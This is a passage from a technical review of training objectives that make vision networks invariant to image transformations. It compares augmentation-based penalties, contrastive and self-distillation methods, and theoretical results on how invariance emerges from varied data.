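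With less perfect clusters, two can even give a lower loss. The average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance, so the class-wise term is, leaving aside the sum over classes, the ratio of the variance within classes to the total variance, each added up over all directions of the representation. Suppose one direction separates animals from vehicles very well, with a variance of 1 within classes and 100 overall. The ratio is then 1/100, or 0.01. Adding a second direction that helps to tell cats from dogs, but less cleanly, with a variance of 1 within classes and 5 overall, raises the ratio to 2/105, or about 0.019. The network needs the second direction to recognise ten classes, but including it nearly doubles the loss. In general, a ratio of sums like this is never lower than the ratio for the single best direction, so the loss rewards keeping only that direction. It is uncertain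 whether this happened in the experiment, but it matches a collapse to one dimension along what is probably the easiest split in the dataset.

Research on a related objective supports this reading. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, finds directions that separate classes and measures the separation along each one. In *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer (2015) trained networks to produce low variance within classes and high variance between them, without the usual classification loss. The results were competitive on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which each have ten classes. A follow-up, *Regularized Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2021), points out that a network may keep improving directions that already separate the classes and neglect the others. To prevent this, the 2015 method trains only on the weakest of the directions,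 of which there are nine for ten classes. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) instead constrains the positions of the classes, and obtains separate clusters "without collapse". So a network can learn ten classes from distances and variances alone, provided that the objective requires all the classes to be apart.

Hernández-García saw a possible link between the two clusters and the brain, because the inferotemporal cortex also represents animate and inanimate objects distinctly, but he calls the link speculative. The clusters persisted in the network that also had the classification loss, whereas the ordinary network's representational similarity matrix was fairly uniform. Animals and vehicles also differ in their typical backgrounds and outlines, so a loss that favours the easiest split might produce these clusters without any deeper resemblance to the brain.

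### The two-class test

To study the features without using all ten classes, Hernández-García trained All-CNN on only the cars and dogs of CIFAR-10. He compared a network trained with only the two invariance terms to one trained with only the classification loss, on ordinary test images and under two adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

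| Test images | Classification loss only | Invariance terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 7.6% | 62.0% |

The difference under attack is large, even without training on attacked images. Hernández-García also found that most images of cars and dogs lay further apart in the invariance network's representation, which could explain why small perturbations moved fewer of them across the boundary.

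One direction is enough to separate two classes, so a collapse to one dimension does no harm here. The high accuracy on unchanged images is therefore not evidence that the method would work for ten classes. Cars and dogs are also especially easy to tell apart, and cats and dogs would be harder.

The attack results also need caution, because FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of a loss. A network can resist them just because its gradients are too small or erratic, while other attacks still succeed. It is mildly reassuring that PGD, the stronger attack, did more damage than FGSM. But the thesis does not explain how the network without a classification loss turned its features into labels, or which loss the attacks followed. It also reports no attacks designed for this network and only one perturbation size.

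The comparison also changes several things at once. One network was trained with the classification loss and the other with view-wise and class-wise invariance terms, and the thesis gives no attack results for a network trained with all three, or with only one of the invariance terms. The gain might come mostly from pulling each class into a tight cluster rather than from the similarity between views. Adversarial perturbations are also quite different from shifts, rotations and brightness changes, and the two-class experiment did not test whether the network classified images more accurately under those transformations.

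## Other training objectives that compare augmented views

Objectives that compare augmented views differ mainly in where they compare them, which distance they use, and how they prevent collapse, a useless solution in which the network responds to all images in nearly the same way. Some, like data augmentation invariance, compare hidden features, and others compare the predicted probabilities or the logits (the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities). The oldest needs no second view, because it penalises the rate at which the output changes as a transformation begins.

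### Tangent propagation

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992), in *Tangent Prop*, developed this method for recognising handwritten characters. Let s(α, x) be the image x after a transformation of size α, such as a rotation by the angle α, with s(0, x) = x. As α grows from zero, the list of pixel values moves along a curve, and the tangent vector t is its initial direction:

t = ∂s(α, x)/∂α at α = 0

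To approximate t, a program rotates the image by a tiny angle, takes the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original and divides it by the angle. Blurring the image slightly beforehand makes the pixel values change smoothly. If G is the function that the network computes and G′(x) holds the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels, the outputs change at the rate G′(x)·t. Training minimises

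E + μ Σₓ Σᵢ ‖G′(x)·tᵢ(x)‖²

where E is the ordinary loss, the sums run over training images and transformations, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, brightening a three-pixel image by adding the same amount to every pixel has the tangent vector (1, 1, 1). If the output is 2x₁ − x₂, it changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, so the penalty is 1. If training changes the output to 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃, the rate and the penalty are both zero, and the output no longer depends on brightness. In a real network the rate varies from image to image, so a zero penalty guarantees invariance only to very small changes around the training images. A network with zero derivatives for horizontal and vertical shifts also has a zero derivative for diagonal shifts. In the same way, six tangent vectors are enough to cover all small affine transformations.

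Simard and colleagues argued that data augmentation slows training, because distorted copies resemble their originals so closely that each adds little information. They also objected that the user can strengthen the pressure towards invariance only by making the distortions larger. In a toy problem, a network with a single input number had to learn a function with three flat stretches. It needed 1,300 passes through the data with tangent propagation and 8,000 with augmentation. Each pass with tangent propagation also took less computation, so training was about ten times faster overall. This problem is much simpler than recognising photographs, though. *Tangent distance*, a later chapter on tangent propagation, says that there had been few experiments with the method, and that its constraint is so strong that a network with too little capacity will not benefit.

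### Agreement between predictions

Comparing two actual views avoids the restriction to tiny changes. Coors, Condurache and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transformation Invariant Representations with Weak Supervision*, run two randomly transformed copies of an image through the same network. If p and q are the predicted probabilities for the two copies, the loss is

L = L_class + λ L_sim,  with  L_sim = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

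where the sum runs over the classes c, and L_class is the classification loss on both copies.

This distance is a cross-entropy, so it depends on confidence as well as agreement. Two copies agree perfectly whether both get probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) or both get (0.9, 0.1), but L_sim is 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A network can therefore lower L_sim by becoming more confident, without making the two predictions more alike, so a gain in accuracy may not necessarily come from invariance alone.

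Coors and colleagues tested L_sim on handwritten digits rotated by any angle. With 100 labelled training images, it lowered the test error from 14.8% to 13.4%, averaged over five runs, compared with a baseline that received the same two copies at each step. With 12,000 labelled images, it made little difference: the error was 3.6% with L_sim and 3.7% without it. Because L_sim needs no labels, they also applied it to unlabelled digits, which lowered the error with 100 labels to 12.2%. L_sim worked best at the last layer, which they take as a sign that forcing invariance on early layers does harm. Hernández-García and colleagues instead covered all layers but gave the early ones small weights.

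Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined a similar term with more varied images. AugMix applies three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotating and shifting, to a photograph. It then blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. Two such images, together with the original, enter the loss

L = L_class(p₀, y) + λ JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

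where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the original and the two mixed images, and y is the label. The classification loss covers only the original, so the label affects the other two only through the second part. That part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, average the three predictions to get M, measure how far each lies from M, and average the results:

JS = ⅓ (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]),  with  KL[p‖M] = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/M(c))

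Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each mixed image. Then M is (0.7, 0.3). The first divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116, and the other two are about 0.023 each. Their average is 0.054. According to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), AugMix used a λ of 12, so the term adds about 0.65 to the loss. The classification loss on the original is only 0.11, so most of the loss in this example comes from disagreement between the predictions. Three identical predictions give a divergence of zero, however uncertain they are, so the term, unlike the cross-entropy, does not reward confidence. The average divergence also cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1, which limits the effect of a badly distorted image.

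Hendrycks and colleagues tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and kept all 15 out of training. The average error rates were:

| Training images | CIFAR-10, no term | CIFAR-10, with term | CIFAR-100, no term | CIFAR-100, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flips and crops | 26.9% | not tested | 53.3% | not tested |
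| Random chains | 17.0% | 14.7% | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 35.9% |

The agreement term helped in all four comparisons, but most of the improvement came from the varied images. On CIFAR-10, mixing alone reduced error by 13.8 percentage points, and adding the term reduced it by another 1.9.

Another test used short videos made from ImageNet photographs, in which the image gradually shifts, rotates or brightens. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how often the predicted label changed between neighbouring frames, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. AugMix lowered the figure for ResNet-50 from 43% to 25% for shifts, from 53% to 32% for rotations and from 65% to 46% for brightness, even though brightness changes were not among the training operations. Random augmentation with the same operations, but without mixing or the agreement term, lowered the figures only to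 42%, 48% and 57%. The experiment does not separate the effect of mixing from that of the agreement term.

### Agreement between losses

DAIR, short for data augmented invariant regularization, places the weakest constraint on the network. Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, compare only the losses on the original image and its view, ℓ and ℓ′:

L = ½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ (√ℓ − √ℓ′)²

If "dog" is the correct class and gets a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the view, the losses are 0.105 and 0.511, and the penalty before weighting is 0.15. The penalty ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If "dog" gets 0.6 for two views, the penalty is zero even if the network splits the remaining 0.4 between cats and foxes for one view and between ships and trucks for the other.

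In a longer paper, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) explain that this weakness is deliberate, because it lets DAIR handle transformations that change the label. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Penalizing differences between the predictions would push the network to give both digits the same label, but DAIR only pushes it to predict both equally well. This advantage disappears for identity-preserving transformations, since they don't change the label.

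The square roots make the penalty mild early in training, when losses are high, and stricter as the network learns. For example, losses of 2.25 and 1 differ by 1.25, as do losses of 1.25 and 0, but the penalty is 0.25 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. A version that penalised the plain difference fell to 10% accuracy on rotated digits, the level of random guessing, when the penalty had a large weight.

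How much DAIR helps depends on whether augmentation already covers the test conditions. In one experiment in the shorter paper, the original training digits lay on their sides, the augmented ones were at various oblique angles, and the test digits were upright or upside down. DAIR raised accuracy from 71.05% to 84.08%. When the augmentation covered every angle, accuracy was 95.82% without DAIR and 95.95% with it. Huang and colleagues suspect that this holds in general, and that well-designed augmentation alone can make a network invariant.

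### Which distance works best?

These experiments differ in their networks, images and transformations, so their results do not show which penalty is best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared six distances under the same conditions in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, applying each to the logits. They call such penalties alignment regularisation.

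For each kind of change, the networks were trained on the original images and one altered version, such as a rotation by 60 degrees, then tested on those and further settings. The table gives a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the worst setting for each image. "Texture" means removing fine detail, and "contrast" includes darker images and negatives.

| Training | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
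|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 38.3% | 15.3% | 54.5% |
| Augmentation only | 76.5% | 49.0% | 77.7% |
| + absolute differences | 79.1% | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| + squared differences | 79.4% | 51.1% | 83.4% |
| + cosine similarity | 76.8% | 47.0% | 80.7% |
| + KL divergence | 75.6% | 46.6% | 79.5% |
| + Wasserstein distance | 76.8% | 49.4% | 82.8% |
| + discriminator | 77.3% | 47.7% | 80.8% |

The last two penalties compare whole batches of original and altered images. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of logits must move to match the other, and the discriminator is a small network trained to distinguish the two sets.

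Wang and colleagues recommend the squared difference, which came first in all three columns. It beat the absolute difference by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs for rotation and contrast. Its lead of two to six points over augmentation alone is more convincing. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because each penalty's result is the best from eight weights, while augmentation alone has no weight to tune. The squared difference lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.3% to 82.0% in the texture experiment and from 81.1% to 78.1% in the rotation experiment, but raised it from 85.2% to 86.9% in the contrast experiment. On handwritten digits, no distance was clearly best.

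Wang and colleagues report that penalizing differences in the probabilities, or in the layer before the logits, gave "substantially worse results", but they give no figures. This is hard to reconcile with the gains from comparing probabilities in AugMix and in the work of Coors and colleagues. The penalty weights may explain part of the conflict, since Wang and colleagues tried none above 1, while AugMix used 12 and Coors and colleagues used 5. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, so a small weight may have had little effect.

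A network can reduce the squared difference between the hidden features of augmented views without changing its predictions, by shrinking all the features and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Data augmentation invariance prevents this by dividing the difference by the average distance between features in the batch. Logits don't need this correction, because shrinking them makes the predictions less certain and raises the classification loss.

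Wang and colleagues also combined the squared-difference penalty with worst-case augmentation, which uses the transformation with the highest loss for each image. This raised a ResNet34's accuracy from 45.4% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 60 degrees. The comparison did not include a network trained with worst-case augmentation alone, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the gain.

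### How labels prevent collapse

A network that ignores its input satisfies all of these penalties perfectly. In supervised training, the classification loss discourages this solution. With K equally common classes, such a network does best by assigning each class a probability of 1/K, which gives a loss of log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

Huang and colleagues use this to work out how large the weight λ must be. The constant network's penalty is zero, so its total loss is log K. The best network's total loss cannot be higher, so its average penalty is at most log K/λ. With ten classes and a λ of 10, that is at most 0.23. A moderate weight is therefore enough to keep the losses on an image and its view close together.

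Too large a weight pushes training toward the constant solution, in which the network gives the same output for every input. In DAIR's experiment with augmentation at every angle, validation accuracy fell from 96.15% to 72.82% when the weight, λ, was raised from 1 to 100. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments on digits, networks with the KL penalty averaged 68.7% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Two normal runs and one at chance level would produce almost exactly these figures.

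A classification loss separates the representations of different classes, but not those of images within a class. A network could map all dogs to one point and all ships to another without raising this loss. When Hernández-García removed the loss and kept only the invariance terms, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 merged into two clusters. Objectives without labels need another way to keep the representations of different images apart.

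### Contrastive learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, and many of its methods compare augmented views. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two views of each of the N images in a batch. For each view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same image from the remaining 2N − 1. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the outputs for two views of one image, the loss is

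ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where k runs over all views in the batch except i, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

A batch of two images gives four views. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the two others, and τ is 0.5, the loss is −log(6.05/8.49), or 0.34. If the network collapses, all similarities are 1, each of the three candidates is equally likely, and the loss rises to log 3, or 1.10. In a batch of 4,096 images, the loss after collapse would be log 8,191, or about 9. The other images thus replace labels, as if every photograph were its own class. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) makes this link precise by deriving a loss of nearly the same form from a supervised objective.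 The drawback is that the loss also pushes apart the representations of two different photographs of dogs.

SimCLR applies the loss to the output of a projection head, a small extra network that Chen and colleagues discard after training. To evaluate the representation that the head takes as input, they freeze the rest of the network and train a linear classifier on its output with labels. With a network larger than ResNet-50, this reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a supervised ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 itself, SimCLR reached 69.3%.

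The choice of transformations matters more in these methods than in supervised training, because it defines the task. With random crops alone, a network can often match two views by colour, since most parts of a photograph have a similar range of colours. When Chen and colleagues increased the random colour changes from an eighth of their usual strength to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

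### Variance-covariance methods

Barlow Twins avoids collapse without comparing different images in pairs. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, make two views of every image in a batch and compute a table C of correlations. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across the batch, between the network's i-th output for the first views and its j-th output for the second views. The loss is

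L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first part, the invariance term, is zero when each output rises and falls in the same way for both sets of views. The second part is zero when different outputs are uncorrelated.

Each part blocks a different form of collapse. Computing a correlation involves dividing by an output's standard deviation, so making the outputs nearly constant does not lower the loss. The network could still satisfy the invariance term perfectly by making all its outputs copies of a single number that varies between images. Every correlation in C would then be 1, and with the 8,192 outputs and λ of 0.005 that Zbontar and colleagues used, the second part would add about 335,000 to the loss. Hernández-García's invariance terms have no such part, which may be why his network kept only one useful direction.

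Zbontar and colleagues tested the two terms of the Barlow Twins loss on ImageNet with a linear classifier. The full loss gave 71.4% accuracy after 300 epochs, the invariance term alone gave 57.3%, and the redundancy-reduction term alone gave 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Longer training with the full loss reached 73.2%. Barlow Twins also worked almost as well with batches of 256 as with larger ones, whereas SimCLR lost about four percentage points at that size.

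VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, borrows its decorrelation from Barlow Twins, according to *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022). One part of its loss keeps each output varying across the batch, and a separate part keeps different outputs uncorrelated.

Other methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, use a loss with no term that pushes different images apart. Instead, they treat the network's output for one view as a fixed target and adjust the weights only through the other view, which passes through an additional "predictor" network.

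All these methods put a projection head between the representation and the loss. Yerxa, Feather and colleagues point out in *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (2024) that the loss therefore only requires that the head can extract something invariant from the representation, which may itself still vary with the transformation.

### Objectives in current vision encoders

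Vision encoders are networks that turn images into representations for many later tasks. A common way to train them without labels is self-distillation, which the DINO family of models uses. *Growing to See* (2026) gives the loss in the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet as

L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 L_KoLeo

The first part compares a "student" network's prediction for one view with a "teacher" network's prediction for another. Each prediction is a set of probabilities over learned categories called prototypes, of which this recipe has 65,536. *DeFM* (2026), which adapts the method to depth images for robots, writes the loss as −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t is the teacher's prediction and p_s the student's. This is the cross-entropy that Coors and colleagues used, with prototypes in place of classes. The second part, iBOT, hides patches of the student's image and compares the student's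 predictions for them with the teacher's.

The views include both large and small crops. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), an encoder for radar images, uses two large and eight small crops of each image. The teacher receives only the large ones. For each large crop, the student is trained to match the teacher's output from each of the other nine crops, which makes 18 comparisons per image.

Without labels, the student and teacher could agree perfectly by assigning every image to the same prototype. Several safeguards work against this:

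- The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so training does not adjust the teacher directly to make agreement easier.
- The version in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) balances the teacher's assignments, so that a batch of images spreads over the prototypes.
- *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) relies on centring, which counteracts a preference for particular prototypes, and sharpening, which keeps the predictions from becoming uniform.
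- KoLeo, the third part of the loss, pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. *Learning latent progression states from spatial heterogeneity in uterine histopathology* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing collapse.

*REFORM-3D* (2026) also uses the same three-part objective to train its encoder for three-dimensional medical scans. These examples show that the objective is widely used, but not how common it is relative to other objectives.

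*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) sorts pretrained encoders into self-distillation, contrastive learning and masked modelling. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image and do not compare augmented views. CLIP, which learns from a very large and varied collection of photographs, is contrastive, but its loss pairs each image with its caption and has no term that compares two views of the same image.

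## The view that varied training data produces invariance without an extra term

An extra term in the loss would be unnecessary if training on labels and varied images already made representations invariant. The flat invariance scores are evidence against this, but they come from three networks, two small datasets and one way of measuring distance. There are also theoretical reasons to expect invariance to emerge, and other experiments have found it.

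### Discarding what the label does not need

The best-known argument comes from information theory. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) use mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. They call n a nuisance if it affects the image x but carries no information about the label y, so that I(y; n) = 0. The random tilt in data augmentation is a nuisance because the program chooses it without regard to the label.

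A representation z is sufficient if it keeps everything that the image reveals about the label, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the image. For any sufficient representation, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The proof is short. The network computes z from the image alone, so z cannot contain more information about the label and the nuisance together than it contains about the image. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, the information about both together is at least I(z; y) + I(z; n), so this sum is at most I(z; x). Sufficiency means that I(z; y) = I(x; y), and substituting this and rearranging gives the inequality.

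For example, with ten equally common classes and images that determine their labels completely, the label accounts for log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a representation contains 5 bits about the image, up to 1.7 of them can be about the tilt, which is more than enough to distinguish left from right. If it contains 3.5 bits, at most 0.2 can be about the tilt. Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance always takes up nearly all of this surplus, so only a minimal representation is insensitive to every nuisance. Depth should also help, because each layer receives only the output of the layer before it and cannot regain information about the tilt that an earlier layer lost.

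This assumes that training discards the surplus. The classification loss does not require it to, since a network could predict every label correctly and still retain every pixel. Achille and Soatto answer that the weights can store only limited information about the training set. For a layer with randomly perturbed weights, they prove that reducing the information in the weights lowers an upper bound on the information in the representation. Ordinary training does not penalize information in the weights, but they argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights from small random batches, acts like such a penalty under certain conditions. It tends to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Such weights need little precision and so store little information.

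Saxe and colleagues (2019) dispute that networks generally discard information as they train. In their experiments, networks with the tanh activation function, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs, lost information about the image. Networks with the rectifier, which All-CNN uses to replace negative values with zero, generally did not. This objection does not affect Achille and Soatto's inequality, which holds however a network comes to lose information, but the claim that ordinary training produces minimal representations is much less certain.

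Augmentation might provide some of the missing pressure. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) studies the information I(S; W) that the trained weights W hold about the training set S. It builds on a known result for losses between 0 and 1: with m training examples, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most √(I(S; W)/(2m)). With 1,000 images, the gap is at most 0.1 if the weights hold 20 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and at most 0.05 if they hold 5. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, augmentation reduced this information.

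Their own bound for augmented training also accounts for two drawbacks. Transformed images differ from the originals, and the trained model depends on which transformations the program drew. Both drawbacks can grow with the largest change that a transformation makes to an image, so moderate augmentation should work best. However, the analysis concerns what the weights retain about particular training images. Connecting this to what a representation retains about the tilt still requires Achille and Soatto's argument.

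### Cases with a proof

In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove that augmentation produces invariance in simplified networks whose layers only compute weighted sums, with no rectifier or other non-linear step. Training uses the squared error and every transformed copy of every image, for example all four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Under these conditions, the network with the lowest training error is exactly invariant, and it is the same one that training would find if the architecture allowed only invariant networks.

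The squared error over all rotated copies of an image already includes a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for those copies. If the correct output is 1, and a network outputs 0.9 for an image and 0.5 for its upside-down copy, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. This equals the squared error of the mean output, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, plus the variance of the two outputs, 0.04. Replacing the network with its own average over all the rotations keeps the mean output the same and reduces the variance to zero, so the loss goes down. The average of a linear network over rotations is another linear network that the same architecture can represent, so a linear network whose outputs vary across the copies cannot minimize the loss.

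Duan and Montúfar also prove that the loss has no other local minimum in which training could get stuck. By contrast, when they replace augmentation with a penalty term on non-invariance, the best network becomes exactly invariant only as the penalty's weight grows without limit.

They tested the result on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with the 9s left out. Using all four rotations of each digit gave 4,000 training images for a two-layer linear network with five hidden units. An invariant network must give the same weight to any four pixels that the rotations map onto each other, such as the fourth pixel along the diagonal from each corner. During training, the weights of these four pixels converged to nearly the same values. The part of the network that was not invariant grew and then shrank towards zero, whereas with the penalty it settled above zero.

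The proof does not apply to an ordinary network such as All-CNN. Averaging a non-linear network over four rotations generally gives a function that a single network of the same size cannot represent, so the step that removes the variance cannot be used. Ordinary training also uses a different loss and a random sample of transformations instead of a complete set. Duan and Montúfar observed that more expressive networks found it harder to learn invariance from data, although other experiments suggest that non-linear networks can learn it with enough data. The proof also concerns only the output, which can be invariant even when the hidden layers are not.

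A second group of proofs covers non-linear networks, but applies to the average output of an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that if the training set includes every transformed copy of each image, the average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant. If the transformation does not change the labels, the average is invariant. This holds throughout training and for every input, including images unlike the training data.

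In the infinitely wide case, the average prediction for an image depends on its similarity to each training image, as measured by a fixed formula called the neural tangent kernel. For a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, rotating two images together does not change their similarity. Rotating the test image therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training images the other way. Since the training set already contains every rotation of each image, this only reorders the set, and the prediction stays the same.

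*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width and allows random augmentation. The proof pairs each network with its transformed counterpart. Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when the dog faces left and 0.6 when it faces right. Flipping all its filters produces a mirror-image network with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If the two sets of starting weights are equally likely and the training data contain both directions equally often, the two trained networks are also equally likely. Their average is 0.75 for both directions. The architecture must permit the flipped filters, which rules out filters with a lopsided shape.

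Real ensembles come close to what the theory predicts. Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 by 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid rotates. On inputs very different from the training data, single networks' predictions varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the averages of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. They also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same label as for the unrotated digit in 15.2 of the 16 orientations, compared with 12.8 for single networks.

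These results also show why the theorem does not apply to a single network. The average is invariant because the members' errors cancel, so the individual members do not have to learn to ignore rotation. In theory, the average is invariant even before training starts. The theorem also does not establish whether any member's hidden layers represent two views alike.

### What training on ImageNet changed

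Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the effects of data, augmentation and architecture in real networks. They compared ResNet18, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. They measured invariance in the next-to-last layer with a variant of the invariance score that uses the angle between two representations instead of the squared difference. The baseline is the distance between the representations of two randomly chosen images, one of them transformed.

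| Transformation | Effect of training on ImageNet | Effect of adding standard augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | more invariant | slightly more invariant |
| Colour and tone | more invariant | mixed |
| Enlargement | no change on average | hardly any |
| Rotation | less invariant | mixed |
| Shear | less invariant | mixed |

ResNet18 became more invariant to shifts even when trained without standard augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips), so the photographs and their labels appear to account for most of the gain. The vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet18 both before and after training, although only ResNet18 has convolutions. Before training, ResNet18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant to them.

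The losses also fit the view that networks learn invariance from varied data. ImageNet photographs rarely show objects at odd angles, so a network gains little from ignoring rotation. To test this, Bouchacourt and colleagues took pairs of photographs from the same class and measured which transformations of one image brought its representation closer to the other's. No transformation helped across all classes, but the best one for each class increased similarity by 3.4% on average. Rotation ranked highest for textiles such as velvet and wool, which have no right way up. Transformations that the network became more invariant to during training were also more likely to be among the five best for a class.

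They conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. The evidence is less direct than this suggests, because they did not train networks on datasets with more or less variation of a given kind. They also judged the similarity of photographs by the features of a trained ResNet18, so their measure of variation in the data depends on what a network learns. The gains are consistent with the flat invariance scores, because the comparison is with untrained networks and not with raw pixels.

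Augmentation had a much larger effect on accuracy than on measured invariance. ResNet18 classified 63.5% of the validation images correctly without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts alone and 70.1% with the usual random crops. However, about 12% of classes did worse with random crops than without them.

### Stability relative to noise

Stronger evidence that good classifiers learn something like invariance comes from small, smooth deformations, which shift different parts of an image by slightly different amounts. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compare a network's sensitivity to such deformations with its sensitivity to random noise. If τx is a deformed copy of the image x, and η is random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount, the relative stability is

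R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩

where f is the network's output and the angle brackets stand for a typical value (in most of their results, the median) over test images and random changes. A value of 1 means that deformations and noise change the output equally. At 0.01, the squared change caused by deformations is a hundred times smaller. The deformations moved pixels by about one position.

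Before training, R was close to 1 in every network. Afterwards, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern architectures, on four datasets that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, log R and log test error had a correlation of 0.97. The test error was roughly 0.2√R, which is about 6% when R is 0.1 and 2% when R is 0.01. Training used shifts, crops and flips, but leaving these out changed R only mildly. The amount of data mattered more. Networks became relatively stable only with about 1,000 or more training images, and R kept falling as the training set grew.

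R can be low even when deformations noticeably affect the output. Petrini and colleagues write it as R = D/G, where D is the effect of deformations and G the effect of noise, each divided by the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. D is the same kind of ratio as in the invariance score. If D is 0.02 and G is 0.2, R is 0.1. If training doubles G to 0.4 and D stays at 0.02, R falls to 0.05, although the network is no more invariant to deformations.

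Larger training sets made networks more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformations, D, rose in some cases and fell in others. D alone predicted test error much less well than R, the ratio of D to noise sensitivity. Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier must respond strongly to small changes near the boundary between two classes, and that relative stability (a low R) lets it learn where to do so from fewer examples. The correlation between R and test error fits this explanation but does not show that lowering R would reduce the error.

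Whether varied data produces relative stability also depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, R rose during training, even on the full datasets. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Petrini concludes that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input but can do poorly with rotations or smooth deformations. Convolutional networks are much better suited to learning to ignore these.

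### How a transformer learns to ignore shifts, rotations and scaling

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, looked for the mechanisms by which augmentation alone might teach a network to ignore a transformation. They studied small transformers that classify three-dimensional shapes from the coordinates of points rather than from photographs. They trained these networks using only the classification loss and a limited number of transformed copies of each shape.

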